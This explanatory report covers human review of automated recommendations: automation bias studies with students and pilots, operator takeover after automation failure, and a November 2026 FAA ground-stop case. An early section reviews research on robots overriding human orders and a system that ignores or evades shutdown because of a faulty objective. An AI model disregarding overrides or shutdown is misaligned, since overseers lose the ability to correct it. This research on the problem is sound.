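If the machine always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average result of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the machine asks only about the new code, which might crash the computer, and runs the old code without asking, since the old code's worst result is −1.

If the machine could show the human everything it had observed, it could always defer to the human without loss. This supports giving an operator the evidence as well as the recommendation. But sharing only some of the evidence can have unexpected effects. Garber and colleagues found examples in which giving the human more information made it best for the machine to defer less often.

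### When the machine's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways for a machine to respond to a series of human orders, some of which are mistaken. An obedient robot carries out every order. The other robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then takes the action that best fits that estimate.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model that acts on its best estimate of what the human wants never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the human is not perfectly rational. Many orders together can show what the human wants even if some of them are mistakes. The robot has to disobey sometimes to gain this advantage, because whenever it obeys, it does exactly what the obedient robot does.

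The advantage can disappear if the robot's model is misspecified (it omits or misrepresents something that matters). In simulations with 10 possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that determined what the human wanted. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than if it had followed orders. A cooling controller could fail similarly if its model covered energy and temperature but not the technician working beside a pump. It would treat the operator's order to keep the pump off as a mistake, because its model included no reason for the order.

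Irrelevant features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still outperformed the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

The researchers also tested a way to detect when the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its own estimate, based on a single order, would have led to the same action. With one common estimation method, a robot that has the right features should almost always agree with a first order. If it agrees less often, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on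 the side of obedience for now.

A programming error can cause the same kind of failure. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system with a 10% chance of a sign error in its measure of what the human wants. If it has the error, it can ignore an order to shut down because the harmful action scores well on its faulty measure. The possible loss is so large that no instructions from the human can make the expected value of their interaction positive. If programmers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown order, the expected value rises to 0.9. This gain disappears if the system can avoid the situations in which the order works. This is a reason to enforce an operator's override, like a safety envelope, outside the program that chooses the changes.

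The operator's model was wrong in case (c) and the machine's was wrong in these examples, so a disagreement alone does not show which model is wrong. A designer who lets a machine disregard overrides therefore needs separate evidence that the machine's model includes what the operator knows.

### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality includes only a review's effect on the change under review, but operators and engineers can also learn from reviews. In case (b), 1,000 reviews lose 180 units. If they reveal a fault whose repair halves the machine's error rate, each later recommendation carries 0.05 units less expected harm, even without a reviewer. This reduction would offset the loss after 3,600 more recommendations.

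Review may also deter careless proposals. Engineers may prepare a change better if they know a colleague will read it, and a supplier may test its software more thoroughly if operators will see every recommendation. If so, removing the check would raise $q$. In case (b), removing it saves 0.18 per recommendation, but a rise in $q$ from 0.1% to 0.3% would add 0.2 in harm. However, review may also make engineers less careful if they expect a reviewer to find their mistakes.

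The inequality also leaves out accountability. After an accident, the public and the courts may want a named person who can explain why a change went ahead. An organisation may reasonably keep an approval step for this purpose even if it prevents little harm. But it would be unfair to blame an operator for missing an error that the job's design made almost impossible to catch.

Finally, average harm can obscure a rare catastrophic error. Suppose 99 of every 100 bad changes do 1 unit of harm each and the other does 9,901, so the average is 100. An operator who catches 60 of the minor errors but misses the catastrophic one has a catch rate of 0.6, as in case (a), but prevents only 60 of the 10,000 units of harm. Lonkar addresses a similar problem in financial documents by setting separate limits for critical errors, so that good results elsewhere cannot compensate for them.

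Even when the averages are correct, a small chance of destroying a plant can have the same average loss as frequent minor losses, although people living beside the plant may not consider the two equivalent. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. For example, an organisation could require review of every change that might cause a catastrophe, even if those reviews cost more on average than they save, and let the system make the others within a safety envelope.

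## How often do people catch bad advice?

Whether a human check is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches bad advice. Psychologists have measured this mostly in flight simulators, where they can plant an error, such as a false fire warning, and see whether the pilot acts on it, which would be unsafe in a working refinery. Flying a simulated aircraft differs from approving changes to a power grid, but in both jobs the operator watches several displays, gets problem reports and recommendations from a computer, and can use other instruments to find out that the computer is wrong.

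*Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a computer even when other evidence contradicts it, produces two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, such as when a dispatcher approves a switching action even though voltage readings show it is dangerous. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the computer did not report it, such as when a dispatcher overlooks an overloaded line because no alarm has sounded. An approval step can prevent only errors of commission, because a missed problem produces no recommendation for a person to reject.

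### Students with and without a computer aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the same simulated flight task with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

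Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six of them, it gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On the other six, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65%, and caught the other 35%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The evidence against the bad advice was on the same screen, and the students knew that this evidence was reliable.

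Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The middle row is calculated by subtracting the first row from the total.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Users therefore gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about 6. Skitka and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that the unaided students outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. On those events, when the aid gave bad advice or none, its users did much worse than people without it.

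If both groups had kept responding at the same rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about 20% of events. This calculation counts every event equally. If errors on the 12 events had each done twice as much harm as errors on the others, the unaided students would have caused less harm overall. In a control room the difference in harm could easily be larger.

The aid did not free much attention for other work either. Students who had it were no better at following the target with the joystick, and they found the task just as difficult.

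### Professional pilots and false warnings

The students had only brief training and nothing at stake, but professionals can also follow bad advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew simulated trips. During preparation, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the engine display falsely reported a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

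Aviation Today also reports an experiment by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment. The pilots with paper checklists had to look at the instruments to work through the list.

Pilots' memories of such events may be unreliable too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of aircraft with computerised displays were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. This makes it harder to learn from near misses by interviewing the people involved. It could also weaken approval forms that ask operators to list the evidence they checked, since an operator could honestly list a reading that never appeared.

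### Pilots approving a machine's proposals

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) comes closer to testing an approval step than the false fire experiment, in which pilots responded to a warning. Management by consent is a form of advisory mode. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions to change altitude, speed or route. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the proposed action or intervene.

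*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines two types of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an *implementation conflict*, the automated system does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way.

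Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of a system doing more than expected. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions stored for the approach, because the designers assumed that a new runway usually means arriving from another direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet the restrictions, but the pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them.

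In their experiment with the 757 pilots, Olson and Sarter found that the pilots often missed the conflicts and let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. The pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss them when the system did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Olson explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits check particular displays to confirm that the expected action has happened. A pilot who expects a new runway to appear will look for it, see it, and have no reason to look for missing altitude restrictions.

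An engineer reviewing a change to a substation's settings could make the same mistake. If the software recommends raising one limit, the engineer will probably check that limit. But if the software will also reset ten other settings to their factory values, the engineer may approve the change without knowing about the resets. The approval screen should therefore list everything that would change, not just the purpose of the change.

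A list helps only if people can read it, though. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was crowded with numbers that looked alike.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected conflicts less well when they had high trust in air traffic control and also when they had low trust in automated systems. Too much trust in automation therefore does not fully explain missed errors. An operator may distrust software and still not know which part of its proposal to check.

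### Does entering a change by hand help?

Requiring operators to enter each approved change by hand might help them notice mistakes. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study that supports this idea. When a system loaded clearances automatically into the flight computer and autopilot, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed unexpectedly, they were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, such as trying to diagnose a faulty autopilot.

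But an earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In 1992, *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* tested whether pilots noticed unacceptable clearances that the researchers deliberately sent. The researchers judged that automatic programming might be better, based on the pilots' error detection and preferences.

Both results are plausible. Entering a clearance forces the pilot to read it, but it also uses time and attention that could go into checking it. Olson argues that automation's effect depends on whether the reduced workload outweighs the lost awareness. An engineer with one patch to install might benefit from typing in the settings, while a dispatcher with five urgent switching actions might not. Typing can also introduce new mistakes.

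### Judging a whole plan

A plan is harder to check than a single command because the operator has to think about what the plan leaves out. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied software that helps airline pilots change their route during a flight. Their starting point was that planning tools often rely on incomplete models of the world and so can fail in situations their designers did not anticipate.

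*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, a report to NASA, describes a test of three versions of flight-planning software with 30 pilots. It reports that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With so few pilots, the difference may come from a small number of people. Still, it suggests that how often people catch bad advice depends on the system's design as well as on the person using it, so a rate measured with one screen layout may not apply to another.

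Olson cites a study of a flight-planning aid in which pilots often followed risky suggestions when the software had not accounted for where hazardous weather was heading. To catch and correct the error, a pilot would have to notice that the weather's movement was missing from the calculation and then work out a route around it, which is close to planning the route again without the software. Olson argues that an operator can lose real authority over such a system if its reasoning is too complex for them to assess.

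### Operators who ignore the advice

Control-room operators may also underuse advice. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. After an hour of training, they spent an hour dealing with three equipment failures, including a faulty pressure controller on a methanol tank.

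Four groups had different kinds of support. The first had paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms. The second had the same procedures, with the alarms ranked by importance. The third had procedures on a screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that suggested what to do.

Many participants in the fourth group followed the on-screen procedures instead of the AI's suggestions. Others did not notice the suggestions at first, or skipped important steps in them. Some tried to follow both the AI and the procedures, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. In the hardest scenario, none of the participants followed a human supervisor's instruction to concentrate only on the reactor alarm.

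The experiment was designed to compare kinds of support, and these observations of behaviour do not measure catch rates. They do show that a person can reject a recommendation without finding anything wrong with it. An organisation that counts every override as proof of careful review would overestimate the operator's contribution.

Some participants used the AI only when they realised they lacked time for the full procedure. Amazu and colleagues suggest that the AI might work best as a supplement at such times. But the 757 pilots were worse at detecting conflicts when short of time, so operators who use the AI mainly when rushed would be relying on it when they are least able to check it.

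### Why people miss errors

People who follow bad advice may dismiss the contrary evidence or never look at it. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario. A pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

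On average, the students had no preference for the computer. They usually chose whichever source was more reliable, regardless of the distance to an airport. Skitka concludes that people make errors of commission mainly because they don't check other sources, not because they see the evidence and discount it. A written problem leaves out the joystick and the time pressure, so it cannot show how people weigh conflicting evidence during a real emergency. But the conclusion fits the behaviour of the pilots who shut down an engine after a false warning and later stated correctly how much evidence they should have had.

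Accepting a recommendation is also less work than checking it. In the first student experiment, those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who believed that it made their responses more accurate (0.59). These correlations do not show what caused the errors. Blind faith is an unlikely explanation, because the students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

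Aviation Today reports that Skitka compares relying on a computer to *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort when other people share the task. In an earlier experiment Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Someone who treats the computer as a colleague may relax in the same way. Some people may also treat it as an authority that knows more than they do.

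Very low and very high workloads can both make people worse at checking advice. Olson writes that people with too little to do get bored and monitor poorly, while people with too much to do concentrate on a few prominent signals and ignore the rest. People under time pressure also tend to use less information and settle on one strategy, and a ready-made recommendation can supply that strategy before they have considered any alternatives. Cockpit automation often makes both extremes of workload worse, because it reduces work during the quiet part of a flight and adds work during departure and arrival, when pilots have to reprogram the computer.

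These experiments may overstate the catch rate for very reliable systems. The students faced 12 failures in about 67 minutes, or one every five or six minutes. A grid dispatcher might see one bad recommendation a month, and would have much less reason to keep checking. But a dispatcher knows the network far better than the students knew their simulated aircraft, and may have more than a few seconds to decide.

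### Which remedies have worked?

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Half the crews had one person and half had two. The task was the same but with four flights instead of eight, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. They told a third group to check and also explained automation bias and how to avoid it. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

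The table includes accountability, which Mosier and colleagues tested separately with professional pilots.

| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Missing unreported events |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining automation bias | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6 | No significant effect |
| Requiring people to check | No significant effect (3.31 of 6) | No significant effect |
| Displaying "Verify" | No significant effect | No significant effect |
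| Adding a second person | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Imposing accountability | No significant effect on performance | No significant effect on performance |

Explaining the bias reduced errors of commission by about a third, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The experiment measured only the two kinds of error, so it does not show whether these students also rejected more good instructions. It also does not show how long the benefit would last, because the students began the task soon after the training.

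The "Verify" prompt failed because it appeared beside good and bad instructions alike, so the students couldn't use it to tell which ones to check. Many approval screens have a similar weakness because they display "Are you sure?" before every change.

The result for pairs is weaker evidence against a second reviewer, because both students watched the same screen and the second also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve. A second engineer with time to study the change and separate evidence about the plant might catch more. But Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a related experiment with two-person crews of professional pilots, so a second signature alone is unlikely to be enough.

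Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Either way, naming an operator as responsible for a change does not guarantee that they will examine it.

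There is also little evidence that choosing more vigilant people would help. In the engine scenario, closed-mindedness was the only personality measure that correlated with a preference for the computer, and the correlation was weak (0.26). The researchers tested many traits, so this result could be due to chance.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can lead to poor remedies because it implies that the operator's attitude is at fault. Organisations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. For example, if the operator never sees the contrary reading, a designer could put it next to the recommendation. The written engine scenario suggests that people can use such information well, especially when they also know how reliable each source is. This display would still need testing on busy operators, since the students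 in the scenario had no other tasks.

None of these experiments tested having operators record their own judgement before they see the computer's, but the unaided students provide some indirect evidence. They had to read the gauges themselves, and they responded correctly to nearly all of the 12 events on which the aid misled or failed the aided students. But they missed about 16 of the 88 events on which the aid would have helped. An operator who made a judgement before seeing the recommendation might avoid both kinds of error, but would need more time for each decision. The extra time would be easier to justify for a planned change to a protective relay than for hundreds of small setpoint adjustments.

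## Can people take over after automation has been doing the work?

In most of the flight experiments, the computer gave bad advice or missed a problem but kept running. Sometimes a computer stops or cannot handle a situation, and a person has to take over. Someone who has only been supervising may not know the system's current state and, after months or years, may have lost the skill to control it. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Unlike automation bias, it can affect an operator who knows that the computer has failed.

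### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who had studied the operators of industrial processes, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator then has to watch the automatic system, which is exhausting, and take over when it cannot handle a situation, which requires skills that the daily work no longer exercises. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plants need more training than before, because their interventions are rare but crucial.

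Suppose 20 grid dispatchers make 10,000 switching changes a year, or 500 each. If software takes over 99% of the changes, each dispatcher makes five a year. Those five will probably be the hardest, since the software handles the routine ones.

Engineers who run large computer services have the same difficulty. According to Kitchen Soap (2013), an operations-engineering blog, designers seldom consider whether a person can do the leftover tasks well. These tasks also depend on the automated ones, and the person has to work at the computer's pace.

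### What the laboratory experiments found

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system (a program that makes decisions from stored rules), and varied how much of the deciding the program did. When the program failed, people who had relied on it heavily took longer to make decisions themselves. They also had lower *situation awareness* (knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next). Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Endsley and Kiris thought the harm came mainly from people passively receiving decisions instead of working them out.

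Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the computer did more of a function or took on a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing data. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so within each experiment the team ranked the degrees of automation, ranked the results wherever the differences were statistically significant, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

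| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it broke down. The team called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. But performance after a breakdown got worse with more automation in only five of the nine experiments that measured it. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The workload result was borderline statistically significant. The correlations describe only the direction and consistency of the effects, so designers cannot use them to predict how much slower or less accurate an operator will be.

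Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects actions. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. One plausible explanation is that people understand a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it.

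The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both. The team also singled out these six experiments after calculating the overall results. The boundary between analysing and choosing is a good hypothesis, but two experiments are too few to show how steep the loss is.

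The team found no degree of automation low enough to bring benefits without drawbacks. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions when their ability to take over is very important.

### Nuclear operators in a realistic simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 pooled experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Together, the four offer little support for the lumberjack effect, at least as the meta-analysis scored them. For example, it recorded a correlation of zero on every measure for an experiment with 20 air traffic controllers. But those controllers performed significantly better with the aid in normal situations. They also did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without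 one, though that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room and behaviour. Eight crews of three ran test procedures on the system that relieves excess pressure. They worked manually in one condition and with three different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system in the others. In every scenario, a valve failed to close.

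More automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the valve. Their situation awareness rose, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.30. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much of the variation in scores an experimental condition explains.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure, because the valve broke but the procedure system kept working. That system could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so good performance does not show how the crew would manage if the procedure system crashed or recommended a wrong step.

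They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, for which crews rated the importance of various plant readings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Crews gave these ratings after each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened.

Eight crews may also be too few to detect a real difference, and the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the fault. Every crew met a faulty valve four times, so the later faults are unlikely to have surprised them. The crews' own reports were closer to the lumberjack prediction, with more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight.

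In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. The dispute then turned to what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) reviews three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow definition, which counts only cases where the automation itself breaks. In some accidents, a faulty sensor has misled automation that was otherwise working as designed, and it makes little difference to the pilots which part is at fault.

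Skraaning and Jamieson, replying to 15 commentaries on that article, argue that the automation failures staged in laboratory studies are unrepresentative. They quote one commentator, Loft, who admits that he and other researchers typically show participants a fixed number of random failures. Participants therefore cannot learn, as experienced operators do, when the automation is likely to fail. Two other commentators, writing about nuclear regulation, agree that results from simple laboratory tasks generally do not predict performance in complex process control.

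### What each side's data can show

The laboratory experiments are fairly good evidence that novices with a few hours' training take over less well after a highly automated aid breaks down. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis did not include real operators in complex settings, and they call its applicability there an open question. They note that aviation accident reports often point to lost awareness as a possible cause. Such reports show that professionals can have the problem, but not how often, because they don't cover successful takeovers.

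The nuclear experiment suggests that automating a procedure need not make a trained crew worse at noticing and handling a fault in the plant. This matters for infrastructure changes because equipment often fails during an otherwise correct change. But the experiment doesn't show that the same crew could finish the procedure if the software stopped halfway and they didn't know which valves it had already moved.

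None of this research measured the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. The students had no long-standing skill to lose, and the nuclear crews had to maintain their licences. Measuring this loss would mean following operators for years after a task is automated and regularly testing how well they do it without help.

### Does advisory mode keep the operator involved?

Advisory mode can still leave the operator out of the loop, even though nothing happens without the operator. Onnasch and colleagues placed the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions, and a program that recommends an action is helping to choose it. A dispatcher who is shown a coming overload still has to choose the switching action, but if the software also recommends opening a particular breaker, it has made most of that choice, even if the dispatcher must still click "approve".

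Dispatchers stay practised only if they do some of the same work as the software, such as comparing alternatives, predicting where the power will flow and checking whether a crew is on the line. A dispatcher who approves 40 recommendations by reading only their titles doesn't practise these skills, and may be little better prepared for a software failure than one who has been supervising an automated system. This is an inference from the experiments, because none of them tested how people performed without recommendations after months of approving them.

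Even routine approval probably leaves operators with some advantages. Each change appears on their screen before it happens, so they may know what has changed recently. If the adviser fails, the changes stop, whereas an automated controller may stop partway through one. With a software patch, the operator can then take an hour to work out the state of the system. In an emergency that leaves only seconds, even a well-informed operator may be too slow.

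Managers cannot tell from approval records whether operators are still practised. They can test this better by withholding the recommendation for a sample of non-urgent changes and having operators work out their own. If the operators' choices get worse or take much longer over the months, the approval step is not preserving their skill. Operators would get similar practice from recording a judgement before they see the recommendation, which could also reduce automation bias.

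### Giving people practice

Operators can also take back a task from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants steered and managed fuel for three 30-minute sessions while a computer handled the engine instruments. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the computer. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Afterwards, both groups detected more automation failures than people who had never taken over.

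The second group's arrangement is an example of *adaptive automation*, in which the division of work changes with the situation or the person's performance. The experiment supports using short periods of manual work to keep people attentive. It did not test whether participants controlled the engine better after a failure, or whether the benefit lasted beyond the experiment.

Rotating control on a real plant worsens performance whenever the computer does the job better than the person. A cooling plant may waste a little energy during a manual hour, but a dispatcher practising on a heavily loaded grid could cause a blackout. Operators can practise the riskier tasks in a simulator, where instructors can also make the automation fail. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and detect later ones better, so the first one should happen in training. None of the 18 pooled experiments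 gave participants this kind of training, so their results may overstate how hard it is for operators who have had it to take over.

The content of the training may also matter. Skraaning and Jamieson cite research suggesting that drivers may understand the automation better if they are taught what they remain responsible for than if they are taught its limitations. They also wonder whether nuclear operators, who train mainly on procedures, learn enough problem-solving to handle failures that no procedure covers.

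Better displays are another possible remedy. Several reviews have found that people recover better from failures when the display shows the automation's goals, reasoning and predicted results. Onnasch and colleagues found no such pattern in their 18 experiments, though they had too few to rule one out. Skraaning and Jamieson think other researchers are too enthusiastic about the idea. For a half-finished change, the display should at least list the steps the system has completed, because an operator cannot work out a safe next step without knowing them.

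Newer research on cars has not settled how supervision affects people. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed earlier findings on drivers who supervise partial automation. Their workload was unsuitable for the task in some studies and similar to that of manual driving in others. Most drivers also have far less training than control-room operators, so even a clear result might not apply to a power grid.

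A designer can also reduce the need for a sudden takeover by giving the system simple rules to fall back on, as in the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues. The plant then keeps running while the operator investigates. This works only where simple rules can keep the system safe without the more capable controller. Engineers also need to test those rules regularly, since they may otherwise run only in emergencies.

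## What happens when the operator's model of the system is wrong?

An operator who takes over a half-finished change has to know which steps the software has already completed. In every change, operators rely on beliefs about the system, such as that a line is dead, that a valve is shut, or that trouble at one site won't spread. Together these beliefs make up the *operator's model* of the system's present state and how it will respond to a change. An alert, skilled and careful operator can still do great harm with a wrong model, so preventing automation bias or keeping operators in practice would not remove the problem.

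### Process models

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the fullest account of such errors in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a control problem. A controller, either a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it from sensors and displays. To choose the commands, the controller needs a *process model*, which contains the current state of the process, how that state can change, and the relationships that must hold between the process's variables.

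Feedback keeps the controller's process model up to date. If feedback is missing, late or wrong, the model becomes inaccurate, and the controller may then give a harmful command or fail to give a necessary one. It may also give the right command at the wrong time, or stop it too soon. Leveson argues that many accidents happen this way, including some in which no component has failed. The command that causes the accident usually looks reasonable given what the controller believed, so an investigator has to find out why the controller believed it.

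A person who supervises automation needs a model of the automation as well as of the system it controls. The pilots had a good model of the aircraft, but they did not know that their flight computer deletes altitude restrictions along with the old runway.

An operator's process model can be wrong about state or about structure. A *state error* is a false belief about the system's present condition, such as thinking that an open valve is closed. A *structure error* is a false belief about how the parts affect each other, such as thinking that a remote site cannot disturb the rest of a network. One good measurement can correct a state error, but a structure error can persist through thousands of them because nothing contradicts it until an unusual condition arises.

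### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The nationwide ground stop of November 2026 involved both kinds of error. It began with a manual change at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, which owns and operates the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper line there with optical fibre. The new line needed a Juniper Networks device that converts signals from older telephone circuits into data packets. According to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*, L3Harris had already installed 68 of these devices without trouble, and officials did not consider the El Dorado job particularly risky.

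An L3Harris technician first tried to install the device on 21 October, but failed and suspended the work. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes FAA administrator Bryan Bedford's testimony to Congress about what followed. When the technician returned on 13 November, he again had considerable difficulty. He did not know that the primary fibre line had a fault, which made the connection unstable and kept the device from configuring itself. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a cascade of messages on the backup copper line that spread across the network.

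The incident also involved a second site, in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. MeriTalk reports that the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older equipment unstable from about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Radar and radio links became intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, at times on both the primary and backup lines, according to the Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. The FAA stopped departures for more than four hours, while about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Those aircraft continued to land safely, according to Bedford's written testimony.

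By then the technician had left the site, unaware of the problem. CNN's *Sources dispute FAA’s account of oversight before nationwide ground stop* reports that hours passed before he returned to remove the device, and that the FAA first had to find someone nearby to let him in. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking the El Dorado and Amarillo sites. As a precaution, the FAA switched off broadcasting on about 60 similar devices.

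The technician made a state error by treating the fibre line as sound, while the people who planned and scheduled the work made a structure error. El Dorado handles little traffic, but its equipment exchanged messages with the rest of the network. When a senator asked why the work took place on a busy Friday, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered that his department had expected the site to have "limited to no impact" on the national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. Bedford also said he was surprised that such a remote site had the effect it did.

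The 68 earlier installations were weak evidence that the job was safe. If each one had a 1% chance of setting off such a flood, independently of the others, all 68 would still go well about half the time. FedScoop says the FAA expects more than 3,600 conversions, which would cause about 36 floods at that rate. The earlier installations also tested the device only under the conditions at those sites, which may not have included a faulty fibre line.

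### Who or what caused the flood?

The companies and officials involved give different explanations. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. It says it had analysed and tested the network's equipment for years, and it has asked a manufacturer to modify its software. Duffy says the device was sound but L3Harris configured it wrongly, sending data round in a loop. Bedford put more weight on the faulty line and the decision to continue.

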